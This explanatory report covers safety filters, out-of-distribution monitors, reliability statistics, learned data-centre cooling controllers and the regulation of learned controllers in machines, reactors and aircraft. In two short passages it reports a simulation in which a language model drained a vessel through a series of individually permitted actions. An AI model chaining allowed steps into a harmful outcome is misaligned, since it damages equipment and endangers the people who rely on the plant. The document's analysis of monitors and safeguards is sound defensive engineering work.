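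But the monitor then has to estimate the bend correctly. It fits a circle to nearby points on the path. Using many points gives a steady estimate but can miss a sharp turn, so the monitor may allow something dangerous. With few points, it detects sharp turns but also reacts to noise and intervenes unnecessarily. The method also covers only the range of bends that the researchers analysed in advance.

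Similarly, the car could assume a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² on dry roads and 3 m/s² on cold, wet ones. It could then drive faster than under a worst-case limit, but its safety would depend on correctly detecting when the road is dry.

### Surprises that a filter can block

A good filter makes some of a learned controller's unforeseen behaviour harmless, because it stops any command that would take the plant out of a correctly calculated safe set. It does this even if nobody has thought of the cause, which could be readings unlike any in the training data, a bad update, or an attacker who has taken over the network. Jäger and colleagues showed this with reversed steering, once they had allowed for what their model left out.

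However, the function h covers only the harms that its designers wrote into it. When hundreds of Waymo cars stood still at dark traffic lights, a filter that prevents collisions would not have intervened. A filter that checks states can also catch harms that a filter checking only individual commands would miss. In Alhazmi's simulation, a language model drained a vessel despite a list of permitted actions, but a filter with the liquid level in its safe set could have stopped it.

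The learned controller's behaviour also matters more than the proof suggests. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle might have the same filter, which assumes 6 m/s² of braking. One has a cautious controller that brakes as hard as it can from 80 metres away. The other has a controller trained for short journey times, which maintains its speed until the filter applies the brakes at 33.3 metres. On a dry road neither car hits the obstacle. On ice, where both need 66.7 metres to stop, the first still stops in time but the second hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

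The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves. But if the model used in the proof is wrong, the amount of damage does depend on the learned controller, especially if training rewarded it for running close to the limit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety controllers are meant to add confidence and don't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### Surprises that defeat the filter

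The filter has no such protection against surprises in the plant, as in the icy road example. A filter for T2's chemical reactor would have had the same weakness, because engineers would have calculated its safe set without accounting for the second reaction.

Faulty sensors can do as much harm as a faulty model. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 10 metres, the filter acts when the obstacle is only 23.3 metres away. Even on a dry road with perfect brakes, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

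On 6 May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff, while in cloud. Within 30 seconds the jet had lost its inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The U.S. Air Force's accident report found that the pilot's instruments showed a false horizon and gave no sign that they had failed. The pilot became disoriented, came down too low to recover, and ejected safely at 710 feet (216 metres). Auto GCAS is meant to protect pilots who have lost track of the ground, but the electrical fault that disoriented this pilot also disabled the system.

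Keeping Auto GCAS running on bad data would have been risky, because it might have turned the jet upside down and pulled it into the ground. For this reason, its designers require it to stay inactive when a system it relies on has failed. Giving the filter its own sensors and power supply is better protection, but it adds weight and cost.

Independent sensors are harder to arrange for a driverless car, because its filter needs the positions of obstacles and usually gets them from neural networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that the safety checks use. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified filter will calculate the stopping distance to the next object behind them. A simple radar that measures only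 distance could catch some of these errors, but it would also make the car brake for harmless objects, such as a metal sign above the road.

### When no safe action is left

The proof also assumes that the plant starts inside the safe set, so the safety guarantee no longer holds if other people's actions put it outside. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres in front of a car moving at 20 m/s. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so h is −18.3, and no braking command can prevent a collision if there is no room to steer away. The filter can still reduce the harm by braking fully, which lowers the speed at impact to about 15 m/s.

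Designers could include such pedestrians in the model by assuming that someone may step out from behind any parked vehicle. If the nearest hiding place is 3 metres ahead, the car may then drive no faster than 6 m/s (22 km/h). That limit might be reasonable beside a school, but few people would accept it on every street with parked cars. Most designs leave out some possibilities because covering them would make the machine useless.

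Two dangers can also require opposite actions. For a jet flying low, diving may be the quickest way to avoid another aircraft, but it brings the jet closer to the ground. If separate filters handle the two dangers, the system needs a way to choose between their commands. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, and may have to break a less important limit to do so. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, if one exists, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

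A filter can at least keep a safe option in reserve. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that always store the most recent plan the monitor has found to be safe. If the monitor can't find a new one, the plant follows the stored plan to its end. Even a neural network can propose the fallback plans, because the monitor checks each one before the system relies on it. But the monitor checks plans against a model, and if the model is missing something, the stored plan may be no safer than the Cruise car's pullover.

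Some plants have no safe fallback like stopping a car. Once T2's cooling had failed, a filter could have raised an alarm but not cooled the reactor. It could have helped only before the batch began, and only if its safe set had included the state of the cooling equipment.

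## Can unforeseen conditions be detected, or counted in advance?

A safety filter protects only against dangers that its model includes. For other dangers, engineers can add a monitor that checks for conditions unlike those the controller was trained on and raises an alarm in time for a fallback controller to act. They can also use test records to estimate how often such conditions will occur. Both approaches are useful, but they work less well for very rare events.

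### How a monitor recognises the unfamiliar

Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data *out-of-distribution*. A monitor scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the reading's distance from the training data. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how variables normally move together. Suppose a reactor's cooling flow usually rises with its temperature, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the flow is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

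Engineers can also train several models on the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. The two formulas for the cooling valve, for example, agreed wherever there was data but gave very different settings at 4 degrees above target. This method gives no warning when all the models make the same mistake.

A monitor that uses prediction error predicts the next reading from the current one and the controller's command, then compares the prediction with the result once the plant has responded. A car braking on an icy road may have an ordinary speed and position, but it slows down less than predicted. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of change, where familiar states lead to unfamiliar results, from states the controller rarely met in training. It notes that methods designed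 to detect one often miss the other.

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a safety proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. The proof that the vehicle will avoid obstacles assumes, among other things, that it responds to commands roughly as its model predicts and that its sonar doesn't miss anything. The monitor would estimate the probability that each assumption still holds, ignoring any that don't currently matter. For example, the sonar assumption doesn't matter when the vehicle has already detected an obstacle. The paper reports no test results, and the monitor would cover only assumptions that somebody has written down.

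### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real novelties. *Conformal prediction* chooses a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. Suppose engineers set aside the scores of 999 readings from normal operation that were not used to train the monitor. They flag a new reading only if at most nine of those scores are at least as high as its own. A new normal reading is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it causes a false alarm no more than 1% of the time.

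*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds largely regardless of how the monitor calculates its scores. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the guarantee to factory control charts. But it holds only while normal operation stays the same. If a pump wears and its usual readings drift, false alarms become more common.

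The guarantee also does not limit how many novel conditions the monitor misses. Such a limit would require examples of those conditions, which designers do not have for conditions they did not foresee.

### How well the monitors work

The broadest recent comparison is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). It covers 15 monitors and six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a humanoid walk, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. The monitors were trained only on normal runs, then tested on four kinds of fault: noisy sensors, sensors that cut out, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator.

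The table shows how many normal moments a monitor would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. The delays are for a different threshold, at which each monitor flagged about 5% of normal moments.

| What the monitor measured | Normal moments flagged | Average delay before an alarm, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors forwards and backwards in time, smoothed (the best) | 12.8% | 11 |
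| Prediction error of a group of models | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Prediction error of one model | 24.0% | 12 |
| Disagreement among models | 34.5% | 27 |
| Distance from the training data | 38.5% | 53 |

Prediction error did better than distance or disagreement, but even the best result is poor for practical use. On a controller that runs 20 times a second, the detector would flag two or three normal moments every second.

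Smoothing the best monitor's score over 20 steps made the monitor more accurate but slower, raising its delay for medium-strength faults from about two steps to six. LaSalle's smoothed trip had the same drawback, but much worse. Late sensor readings were especially hard to detect, because a reading from a moment ago still looks normal. On two tasks, the best monitor scored about 0.68 for this fault, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

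Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing monitors. Scores tend to drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the end of a run with its beginning can make drift look like detection. Eight of the 15 monitors, including the best one, appeared to detect a fault in runs that had none. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they are based on comparing each faulty run with a normal run at the same moment.

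Results on a real robot are better in some ways. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for a humanoid robot and set its thresholds using three one-minute normal runs. They then deliberately introduced pushes, extra loads, motor failures and other faults. The monitor caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised a false alarm in one of 15 normal runs. Three older methods each caught fewer than a third of the abnormal runs.

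Fifteen normal runs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, because one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. In simulation, where the team could run thousands of trials, they allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of normal runs. The monitor then caught 67% to 75% of the abnormal runs, depending on the task.

The monitor worked better when it used the single most unusual measurement than when it averaged all the measurements, because a fault often affects only a few joints or sensors. Averaging hid the power swings at Caorso for a similar reason.

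### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

An alarm that detects unfamiliar conditions can go off when there is no danger. For example, a robot that has learned to stack blocks may stack a slightly larger block without trouble, even if it has never seen one that size. Dangerous conditions can also look normal. The Iberian grid's voltage was within the permitted range a minute before the grid began to collapse.

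In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor based on distance from the training data. Their robots sorted and stacked blocks, pushed objects into place and folded a rope into a pretzel shape, sometimes with changed shapes or starting positions. The monitor flagged 76% of the runs in which the robot succeeded.

Their own monitor combined two signals. One measured how unfamiliar the camera images and other inputs were. The other measured how scattered the actions were when the controller generated many possible ones for the same moment. If a robot could go left or right around an obstacle, its controller should produce two tight clusters of actions, so a wide scatter suggests that the controller is uncertain.

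| When the monitor raised an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals were high | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals were high, with a stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal was high | About 100% | 95% |

The combination is clearly better than distance alone, but it would still interrupt about a third of successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports similar difficulty with a robot controller that succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Five standard novelty detectors predicted its failures with balanced accuracies of 0.54 to 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5.

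Some researchers train monitors to predict danger directly. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) describe a monitor that predicts when a car is about to leave its operating domain. In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) forecasts safety violations for a simulated car and a simulated taxiing aircraft. These monitors should raise fewer alarms about harmless novelties, but they have to learn from examples of danger. Those examples usually come from a simulator, so they leave out dangers the simulator doesn't model.

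### Why no monitor works everywhere

Better monitors could improve these figures, but there is a mathematical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every situation. They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough normal examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate whatever the novel inputs are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version of this work.

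One obstacle to detection is that normal and unforeseen conditions can produce the same readings. Suppose a reading of 140 degrees can occur both in normal operation and during some new fault. Whether to raise an alarm at 140 depends on how common the fault is, and normal data contains no information about that.

Even without the overlap, detection can fail. Suppose the training data includes readings of 120 and 122 degrees but nothing in between. In one plant, 121 could be a normal reading that hasn't come up yet, while in another it could occur only during a fault. Both plants could have produced the same training data, so no method can be right about both. More data makes the gaps smaller but never closes them all. Fang and colleagues proved that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, detection fails in this way for methods of limited complexity, which include neural networks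 of a fixed size.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that OOD detection can fail even when any method is allowed. But they proved that it becomes learnable if every novel input is more than a fixed distance τ from every normal one. A monitor can then accept readings within τ of a training example and reject all others. It catches every novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data covers more of the normal range.

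The right value of τ is hard to know in advance. T2's unknown second reaction began at 390°F, ten degrees above the owner's hottest test batch. A monitor with τ set to 5 degrees would have flagged it, although the cooling had already failed by then. With τ set to 20 degrees, the monitor would have raised no alarm until 400°F. Nobody at T2 knew enough about the reaction to choose τ correctly.

Filling the normal range with examples also takes far more data with every extra variable.

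These theorems rule out a monitoring method that works on every plant. A monitor may still work on a particular plant, but engineers have to show that it does. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do reasonably well because real data is often easier to handle than the worst cases in the proofs.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any hour and catches 95% of dangerous conditions its designers did not foresee, which occur once in 10,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours, it raises about 100 false alarms and 0.95 real ones on average, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

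Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 hours. The robot monitor built by Munn and colleagues is far from that. Its normal runs lasted ten minutes at most, so it raised its one false alarm within two and a half hours of normal operation.

Whether a hundred false alarms for each real one is acceptable depends on how much disruption each alarm causes. The owner of a delivery robot may not mind if the fallback controller only slows it for a few seconds, but the owner of a chemical plant will probably disconnect a monitor that shuts the plant down at every alarm. People also stop paying attention to alarms that are nearly always false.

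Requiring two monitors to agree helps if their errors are independent. Two monitors like the one in the example would both raise a false alarm in 0.01% of hours, and both would detect about 90% of real dangers. Nearly half of the joint alarms would then be real. In practice, the same glare or worn sensor can cause errors in both monitors, so the improvement is usually smaller.

### What a clean record shows

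Before relying on a monitor, engineers want to know how often dangerous conditions will occur. If an event has never occurred in tests, its rate is probably low, and a short calculation shows how low.

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of producing the event. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after n trials without the event, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, n trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

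A kind of accident that has never happened in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. T2 completed 133 of its larger batches safely, but that record is consistent with an explosion as often as once in 44 batches, or about every 15 weeks at three batches a week.

The rule assumes that conditions do not change. A software update might introduce a new fault, so the miles driven before it count fully only if the update could not affect the event in question.

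The trials also have to be independent. In the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of Waymo cars had the same problem on the same evening, so a day in one city would be a better unit for such events than a mile. A company that had operated in ten cities for three years would have about 11,000 city-days, however many cars it ran. If it had never had a particular citywide failure, the rule would still allow one every 3,650 city-days, or about one a year across the ten cities.

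### Counting what has happened only once

The rule of three applies to an event that somebody has already named. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen before.

Suppose a plant has logged 10,000 disturbances and sorted them by kind, and 40 of them were each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is because a disturbance picked at random from the log has a 0.4% chance of being different in kind from the other 9,999. The next disturbance is in nearly the same situation, except that it is compared with 10,000 disturbances instead of 9,999.

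If the plant has 50 disturbances a week, a new kind should therefore appear about every five weeks. This rate affects how much the plant's operators should rely on written procedures for recognised conditions. With a new kind every five weeks, the plant needs people or equipment that can cope with the unfamiliar. It would need them less if a new kind appeared only every fifty years.

The estimate gives the frequency of new kinds of event but not their severity. The 40 single events might all have been harmless, and the next new one might destroy the plant. The estimate also depends on how people sort the log. If they put every cooling problem in one category, fewer categories will contain only one event, and the estimate will fall even though the plant is no safer.

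Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes that future disturbances come from the same conditions as past ones. It is also based only on disturbances that the plant's instruments recorded. If a monitor misses half of the unusual ones, new kinds will seem rarer than they are.

### Failure rates too low to test

For some machines, even an enormous test record is too small to show that they fail rarely enough. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers flight software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years to appear.

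They then asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after researchers removed the first bug to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

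Running several versions of the program side by side does not solve the problem either. If three versions failed independently, each once in 1,000 flights, all three would fail together once in a billion flights. But different programmers can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible test could show that such rare failures are independent.

Other experts on software reliability broadly agree. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while accepting that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

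The argument is weaker for equipment that acts only occasionally. An automatic trip that fails less than once in 10,000 demands may be good enough if the plant needs it about once a year, and 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. This is a good reason to add a simple safety device to a learned controller, since the two together can be far more reliable than anyone could show the controller to be alone. But the calculation again assumes that the two fail independently, and the failures of the pilot and Auto GCAS were not independent in the F-16 that crashed in South Korea.

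### Getting more from each test

Simulation is the obvious way to run more tests. To show a failure rate below one in a million, which Bye gives as the requirement for nuclear process control, engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If each simulated trial takes a minute, a thousand computers can run them all in just over two days.

However, the result applies only to the simulator. The delivery robot built by Jäger and colleagues had no failures in 4,000 simulations, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 1,300. Yet the real robot broke its limit in every set-up that used the same monitor. More simulations of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

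Engineers can also concentrate testing on situations where they expect trouble. Suppose one freeway trip in 10,000 meets a closed lane. If a car handles 300 staged closures correctly, its failure rate is below about 1% per closure, or about one failure at a closed lane per million trips. Showing the same thing with ordinary driving would take 3 million trips. The smaller test is valid as long as the staged closures resemble real ones and the figure of one in 10,000 is right.

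A program can search for unknown unsafe conditions by using each test result to choose the next test. Suppose a simulated car hits an obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead but stops in time for one at 60 metres. The program tries 40 metres next, then keeps halving the range in which the outcome changes from hitting to stopping. After six of these runs, it has found the distance where the change occurs to within a metre.

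Real searches are harder because they involve many variables, and the unsafe region may have several separate parts. Sharifi warns that similar inputs to a neural network can produce very different outputs, so a safe result at one point doesn't mean nearby points are safe. He searched a simulated driving system for the border between safe and unsafe combinations of road conditions and network mistakes. His program evolved the conditions and the mistakes separately, then tested them together. It found the border more effectively and efficiently than a standard evolutionary search.

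A search like this is probably the best of these methods for finding unexpected failures, since it can combine ordinary conditions in ways no designer would think to try. But it can vary only what the simulator includes. It also doesn't produce a failure rate, because finding 50 ways to crash doesn't show how often any of them occurs on the road.

The remaining option is to count outside evidence, such as the record of an earlier version, a proof about part of the system, or experience with similar machines. In a simple statistical model, outside evidence worth m clean miles changes the bound from 3/n to 3/(m + n). To claim that an accident happens less than once in a billion miles, a company with 270 million clean miles would need outside evidence worth another 2.73 billion. That is more than nine-tenths of the total, and the company would have to explain why it applies to the new car.

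## What should designers build in, and what do regulators require?

Tests can't show how a learned controller will behave in every condition, so designers also try to limit the harm its mistakes can do. Different measures help in different unforeseen conditions, and regulators so far require only some of these measures.

### Limiting the harm from a mistake

The best protection is a plant whose own feedback shrinks disturbances. The extra absorbers in the RBMK reactors brought them closer to this. A stable plant can tolerate many controller errors, whatever their cause. T2 might have gained this stability by making its additive in many small vessels, which lose heat quickly through their walls, although this would have cost more. A later owner loses the protection by giving up stability for more output.

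If designers can't change the plant, they can cap the range of the controller's commands. Suppose a tank settles at 20 degrees plus 2 degrees for every kilowatt of heating, and becomes dangerous at 160. A mechanical stop that limits the heater to 60 kilowatts keeps the tank at or below 140 degrees, whatever commands the network sends. But the cap may not be enough if the tank itself changes. If something cuts the tank's heat loss by a fifth, the same 60 kilowatts heats it to 170 degrees.

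The cap also has to cover the combined effect of the controller's actions. In Alhazmi's simulation, each step the language model took was permitted, but together the steps drained a vessel. In the PUR-1 test, commands from Idaho moved only one auxiliary control rod. If such a rod is worth less than β, even pulling it all the way out of a steady reactor can't make the power multiply many times within a second.

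Capping how fast a network can move equipment gives other protection time to work. Engineers set a trip for the fastest rise they have analysed, and a network that could open a valve suddenly might cause a faster one. A cap on valve speed keeps the trip setting valid. However, the cap also delays the controller's corrections, and late corrections can make swings grow. The X-15 went out of control in roll when its MH-96 controller commanded faster movements than the tail could make. Designers should therefore train and test the network with the cap in place.

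An independent trip, with its own sensors and power supply, protects against the widest range of unforeseen conditions. It can shut the plant down after a bad command, a false reading in the controller or an unexpected change in the plant, as long as the danger shows up in the variable it measures and shutting down is safe. LaSalle's 118% trip met both conditions, but at Chernobyl shutting down was unsafe.

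Widening the permitted range in tested steps helps with dangers that give some warning. If a reactor's decay ratio is 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.7 as operators lower the flow in equal steps, they can see the trend and stop. The method is much less useful when the danger starts suddenly. T2's owner could have gone from 360 to 370 to 380°F without learning anything about the reaction that began at 390°F.

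Freezing the network prevents it from changing for the worse in service, as Rohrs's controller did when a small vibration kept raising its gain. The owner can still adjust for worn pumps or drifting sensors by retraining a copy of the network on new data, testing the copy and installing it as a new version.

Stopping the whole fleet after a new kind of incident guards against faults that every copy of the controller shares. Suppose a company has 4,000 machines, and each meets an unforeseen hazard about once in 1,000 days. The fleet then averages four incidents a day. If the machines keep running while engineers spend a week finding the cause, the company can expect 28 incidents. If it stops them at once, it loses a week of business but doesn't need to understand the fault first.

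This works only if the machines can stop safely or another controller can take over. In a data centre, the servers keep producing heat, so a person or another controller has to keep the cooling running.

### Learned control of data-centre cooling

Google and its AI company DeepMind combined several of these measures in one system. In 2016 they built a program that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment in data centers, and managers decided whether to follow its advice. This cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators found the advice took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the system could act by itself (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018).

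From 2018, an AI system controlled equipment in several data centres. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict the results of possible actions. It discarded any action it was unsure about and checked the rest against constraints written by the operators. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints. If the AI still broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch the AI off at any time and return to the older rules, which were a good fallback because they had already been used to run the same equipment.

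Google also gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower range than it might have used, and planned to widen the range later. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the plant's performance before AI control grew from 12% to about 30%.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer comparison with a similar method. They worked with the equipment company Trane at two sites, a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. A learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated days for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

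The controller had two kinds of limit. It had to obey 59 constraints on its own actions, such as the range of a temperature setting, and software could guarantee these by never considering an action that broke one. Another 24 constraints applied to future sensor readings, and for these it had to rely on predictions from a group of networks. It rejected an action if

μ + ασ > u

where μ is the average predicted reading, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8°C, the average prediction is 7.4 and α is 1. The controller accepts the action if σ is 0.3 but rejects it if σ is 0.9. As with other monitors based on disagreement, this fails when all the networks make the same mistake.

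Early on, the networks all had the same fault. The old rules had nearly always chosen the same actions, so the recorded data held little information about what other actions would do. The networks learned to predict energy use from the conditions, often without using the actions at all. Their predictions matched the records well but were useless for choosing actions. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

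Managers also had great difficulty listing every constraint in advance, though they could easily look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable. Some of the constraints they listed conflicted, so at times no action was allowed. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them as well. If people who know a building well can't list all its known limits, a list of constraints is unlikely to cover limits that nobody foresaw.

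Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day instead of freezing it, and let it try some actions partly to learn their effects. This was reasonable in a building where small violations were permitted and the existing control system could alter unsafe commands, but it would be much harder to defend in a chemical plant.

### Cooling in 2025 and 2026

It isn't clear whether Google's data centres still run the 2018 system. Its controller was learned, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it may only have predicted the results of possible actions and picked the best one. For commercial cooling, the survey counts only the two experiments with Trane, and notes that these are not a broad, lasting rollout.

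Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI for cooling, makes the largest recent claim. It reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, is installing its reinforcement-learning agents throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres. When thousands of processors start work at once, an ordinary PID controller responds only after the coolant warms up, three to five minutes late. The agent monitors electrical power instead and responds within ten seconds. In tests on working equipment, it cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%.

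Operators currently overcool their equipment to leave room for those overshoots, and Phaidra argues that they can now safely run warmer water. This saves energy, but if the agent fails and a PID controller takes over, the controller will still respond minutes late and will have less margin. Processors slow themselves down when they overheat, so the likely result is lost work. In a plant without that protection, reducing the margin could be dangerous.

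Other operators are more cautious. In October, Aligned Data Centers agreed to use a different Phaidra product that only reads data and advises staff (Salivio, 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*). In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 71% of respondents would let a trained AI analyse sensor data and alarms. Only 31%, down from 35% a year earlier, would let it control equipment settings, such as cooling targets within fixed ranges, and 16% would let it change how equipment is configured. The survey asked about AI in general, so some of the distrust may come from chatbots' mistakes.

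An operator also can't assume they will get the advertised savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at another site. The industry still cites Google's 40% from 2016, which is several times the savings measured in the Trane experiments.

### Bye's case for confinement

Cooling controllers are tolerable partly because their mistakes usually have minor consequences. A mistake in a nuclear plant could be much more serious, but Bye would accept a learned controller there if engineers can test it and a separate safety loop backs it up. The argument follows the three questions of nuclear risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Engineers answer the first two by testing the controller, and the safety loop limits the consequences. In such a design,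 "the safety claim may rest upon the traditional systems, not the AI".

This is a good argument, and it avoids having to prove that a network will never fail, which is impossible. But the controller still affects how often the safety systems have to act. Suppose a trip fails once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needs it once a year, it will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller pushes the plant to the trip 50 times a year, the same trip will fail about once in 200 years. Designers therefore need to limit the number of trips as well as test the trip itself, and should take the controller out of service if it exceeds that limit.

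Bye also doubts that engineers can always tell when a system is confined. Maintenance software has no direct connection to the controls, but its bad advice may leave a backup pump with a hidden fault that nobody notices until an accident. AI used in design could leave similar faults if its assumptions are wrong. A program that searches old incident reports is harmless while engineers read the results at their desks, but it becomes part of the control loop once someone uses it to advise the control room during an emergency.

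Bye also worries that AI may bring common causes of failure that nobody has thought of yet. For example, engineers might use the same AI tool to design a controller and to calculate the settings of the trip that guards against it. A mistake by the tool could then affect both, even if they have separate sensors and wiring.

Bye wants people to oversee any AI in the control loop, but asks whether they can oversee something they have no insight into. The answer may depend on how often the AI sends commands. An operator has time to question a cooling command that comes every five minutes. When a network sends a thousand commands a second, like the one on EXL-50U, the operator may be able to do little more than watch the results and switch it off if necessary.

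### European machinery law

The most specific legal limits on learned controllers are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery such as factory robots but not aircraft or most road vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. The date was 14 January in the original text, before it was corrected.

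The regulation legally requires the usual engineering order, in which warnings to users come last. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", it adds that the control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must also prevent the machine, while it is learning, from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard.

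The rule about movement space keeps a machine within a permitted space, and engineers can enforce part of this limit with a mechanical stop. The rule doesn't restrict the machine's surroundings, so a robot arm inside its permitted space can still hit someone who walks in. The ban on dangerous changes doesn't require manufacturers to freeze a learned controller, but if they let it keep learning, they have to show that no change will be dangerous. Freezing it may often be the easier way to comply.

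The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires manufacturers to carry out a risk assessment that includes hazards from the machine's intended evolution, but only those "foreseeable" when it goes on sale. Protection against unforeseen hazards therefore has to come from the limits on behaviour. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year. An outside body must assess any learned component that performs a safety function and keeps evolving.

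In September 2025, industry groups asked for a delay, citing concern that people would interpret the new requirements differently (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, 2025). In July 2026 the EU changed how this law fits with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. Those requirements include risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Manufacturers will therefore have to follow the new machinery rules for up to a year and a half without knowing the final form of the AI rules. In the meantime, they can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

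### Aircraft, reactors and cars

The same 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, but leaves existing aviation authorities in charge of approving those components. Aviation authorities have mostly issued guidance so far. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that engineers train before it enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates frozen systems from those that keep learning, and proposes introducing AI gradually, starting with uses where a mistake matters less.

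American nuclear rules apply to a reactor whatever controls it, so a learned controller would have to keep the plant within its technical specifications. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rules didn't explicitly mention AI or autonomous control. Any AI would have to meet the requirements for instruments and controls, which get stricter the more safety depends on the system. At the time, nuclear plants used AI only for work unrelated to safety.

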